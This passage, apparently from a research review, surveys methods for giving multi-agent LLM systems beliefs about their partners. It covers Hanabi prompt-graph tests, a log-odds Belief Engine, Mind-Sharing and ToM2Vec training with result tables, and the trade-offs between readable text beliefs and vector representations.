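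A weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, did respond to the graph in its prompt. It chose correctly 80% of the time with a correct graph, 10% with no graph and 4% with a false one. The correct and false graphs had the same form, so the content clearly mattered, and the comparison is close to an edit test. But the false graph listed the green card as immediately playable, which comes close to naming an action.

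The 90% rate of overriding correct recommendations, described earlier, came from Llama 3.1 70B. The two Gemini models overrode them 0% and 5% of the time. Llama chose correctly in all 20 trials without a shortlist and in all 20 when it had to use one, but in only two when the shortlist was optional. It apparently matters whether the harness presents the program's result as advice or as a rule, though perhaps only for some models.

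Better decisions in one situation did not raise scores much over a whole game. Adding the graph raised Llama's average score from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 25, but with ten games per version, the difference could be due to chance. In five-player games with Gemini Flash, a graph that included second-order beliefs lowered the average from 3.3 to 1.7.

A program can also maintain the belief and leave the choice of action to the model. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues) does this for agents that debate a proposition. Software collects the arguments and updates the agent's stance with a log-odds rule. The log-odds of a belief with probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In the simplest rule of this kind, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose A gives a 50% chance that B favours room 2, and B then makes a choice that is three times as likely if B favours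 room 2 as if it doesn't. The rule raises A's belief to 75%, and a second such choice raises it to 90%.

Because the program does the arithmetic, the belief can't change with the model's wording. But the program controls only what the agent believes, and the model still has to act on the result, as with the solver that checked the city agents' beliefs for contradictions.

### Training agents on their partners' thoughts

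Training can strengthen the link between stated beliefs and actions without a program that can choose actions. It can also give graders something to check an agent's beliefs about its teammate against, because researchers can read what both agents write during training.

An early example is Mind-Sharing, from *Sharing Minds during MARL Training for Enhanced Cooperative LLM Agents* (2024). Two LLaMA-2-7B agents learned to play Hanabi together through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by playing together and receiving rewards. Each agent had to infer what its partner was thinking, and the researchers rewrote the partner's hidden thoughts as the correct answer. Training on these answers raised scores and reduced the amount of practice the agents needed. It also made them better at inferring a partner's thoughts, including in games with partners they had not trained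 with.

The training could improve both inferences and scores without the inferences causing the better scores. For example, practice at predicting a partner may improve the model's internal representations even if the inference it writes down doesn't affect its actions.

In October 2026, Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced written beliefs with vectors, which are lists of numbers in the form the model uses internally. They argue that a sentence such as "Bob will fetch a dish" commits the agent to one guess, while a vector can represent several possibilities at once. Training their system, ToM2Vec, works as follows:

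1. The partner writes its reasoning.
2. The system records the model's internal state at ten points in that reasoning, from beginning to end.
3. The other agent sees only its own view of the game and produces ten vectors of its own.
4. Training adjusts this agent so that its vectors point in the same directions as the partner's.

If *z*₁ to *z*₁₀ are the partner's vectors and *ẑ*₁ to *ẑ*₁₀ the agent's, training minimises:

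loss = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(*ẑ_k*, *z_k*)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss is 0 when all ten pairs do. The agent receives no reward for winning. During play, it first produces its ten vectors, then writes its reasoning and chooses an action with those vectors in its context.

The most useful comparison is with a second agent that Sivakumaran and colleagues trained to summarise its partner's reasoning in words. Both agents started from Qwen3-8B.

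| Measure | Untrained | Trained to write the partner's thoughts | Trained to produce vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Decrypto, team decodes the clues | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Correct about the partner's next action | 55.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| Correct about what the partner thinks the agent is doing | 41.7% | 46.7% | 52.3% |

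Vectors did better than words on every measure here, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four games, Overcooked. Sivakumaran and colleagues also call the improvement in negotiation significant, although in their own test vectors did not differ significantly from any other method (*p* = 0.078 against the untrained model).

The vectors contain information about the partner. One test compared vectors taken from the partner's real situation with vectors from a different kitchen or from a partner intent on sabotage. In 98.6% of cases, the partner's actual reasoning was most predictable from the vectors for the real situation. However, this doesn't show that the agent acts on that information. Training also changed the model's weights, so the agent might play better even without the vectors.

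Another experiment by Sivakumaran and colleagues would suit an edit test. The partner starts midway between onions to the west and dishes to the east. As the partner walks east, the agent increasingly expects it to be thinking about dishes. A researcher could insert vectors from a run in which the partner walks west and check whether the agent changes its own plan. They don't report such a swap.

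ToM2Vec added about 1.2 seconds to decisions that took 11.5 seconds without it, and training needed 84 GB of memory. The method also requires access to the model's internal states and a training partner that runs on the same model and whose reasoning is available. But the trained agent can then play with other partners. In Overcooked, it scored 17 points more than the untrained agent when the partner was GPT-5.4, and 8 points more when the partner was a Gemma 4 model.

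### Beliefs that people can read

Three of these studies changed a belief, or the information that represents it, and measured the effect on an action or a prediction of one. The wildfire results are good evidence that beliefs govern predictions in that system, and the pedestrian results are good evidence that beliefs have a small influence. The Hanabi study is the only one of the three in which a language model chose its own action, and the model did not write the belief. The main evidence for *ABBEL*, whose design forces information through the belief, and for the two training methods is performance.

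Replacing text with vectors removes several uses of a belief field. If A writes "B will take room 2", the harness can compare that statement with what B does, and a person can correct it when B's plans change. Nobody can read or type the equivalent ten vectors. Researchers can train a probe to interpret them or ask the agent questions, but either method can give a wrong answer. Researchers can also swap vectors between situations to see whether the action changes, although a swap may alter more than the one belief they want to test.

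Readable labels can also be misleading. The wildfire system learned its six beliefs without being told what residents believed, and a special term in the model tied each number to its label. When the researchers removed this term, all six numbers became negatively correlated with what residents had reported in the surveys, so a high value for "I might become injured" went with less fear of injury. The numbers still determined the system's predictions, which became slightly better for reactions (87% against 84%) and worse for evacuation decisions (86% against 92%).

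The gap between vectors and text may also reflect the accuracy of the beliefs more than their form. In Overcooked, the untrained agent that received its partner's true plans in words averaged 117.7, while the agent with vectors averaged 106.7. Text can therefore guide an agent well when it contains the right information, at least if that includes the partner's next move. A designer who can get accurate predictions from a log or a simple program may have little reason to replace readable beliefs with vectors.

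If an agent used vectors to choose its action and also wrote a belief for people to read, the written belief would be a separate report, like a belief field placed after the action. Correcting it would not change what the agent does.
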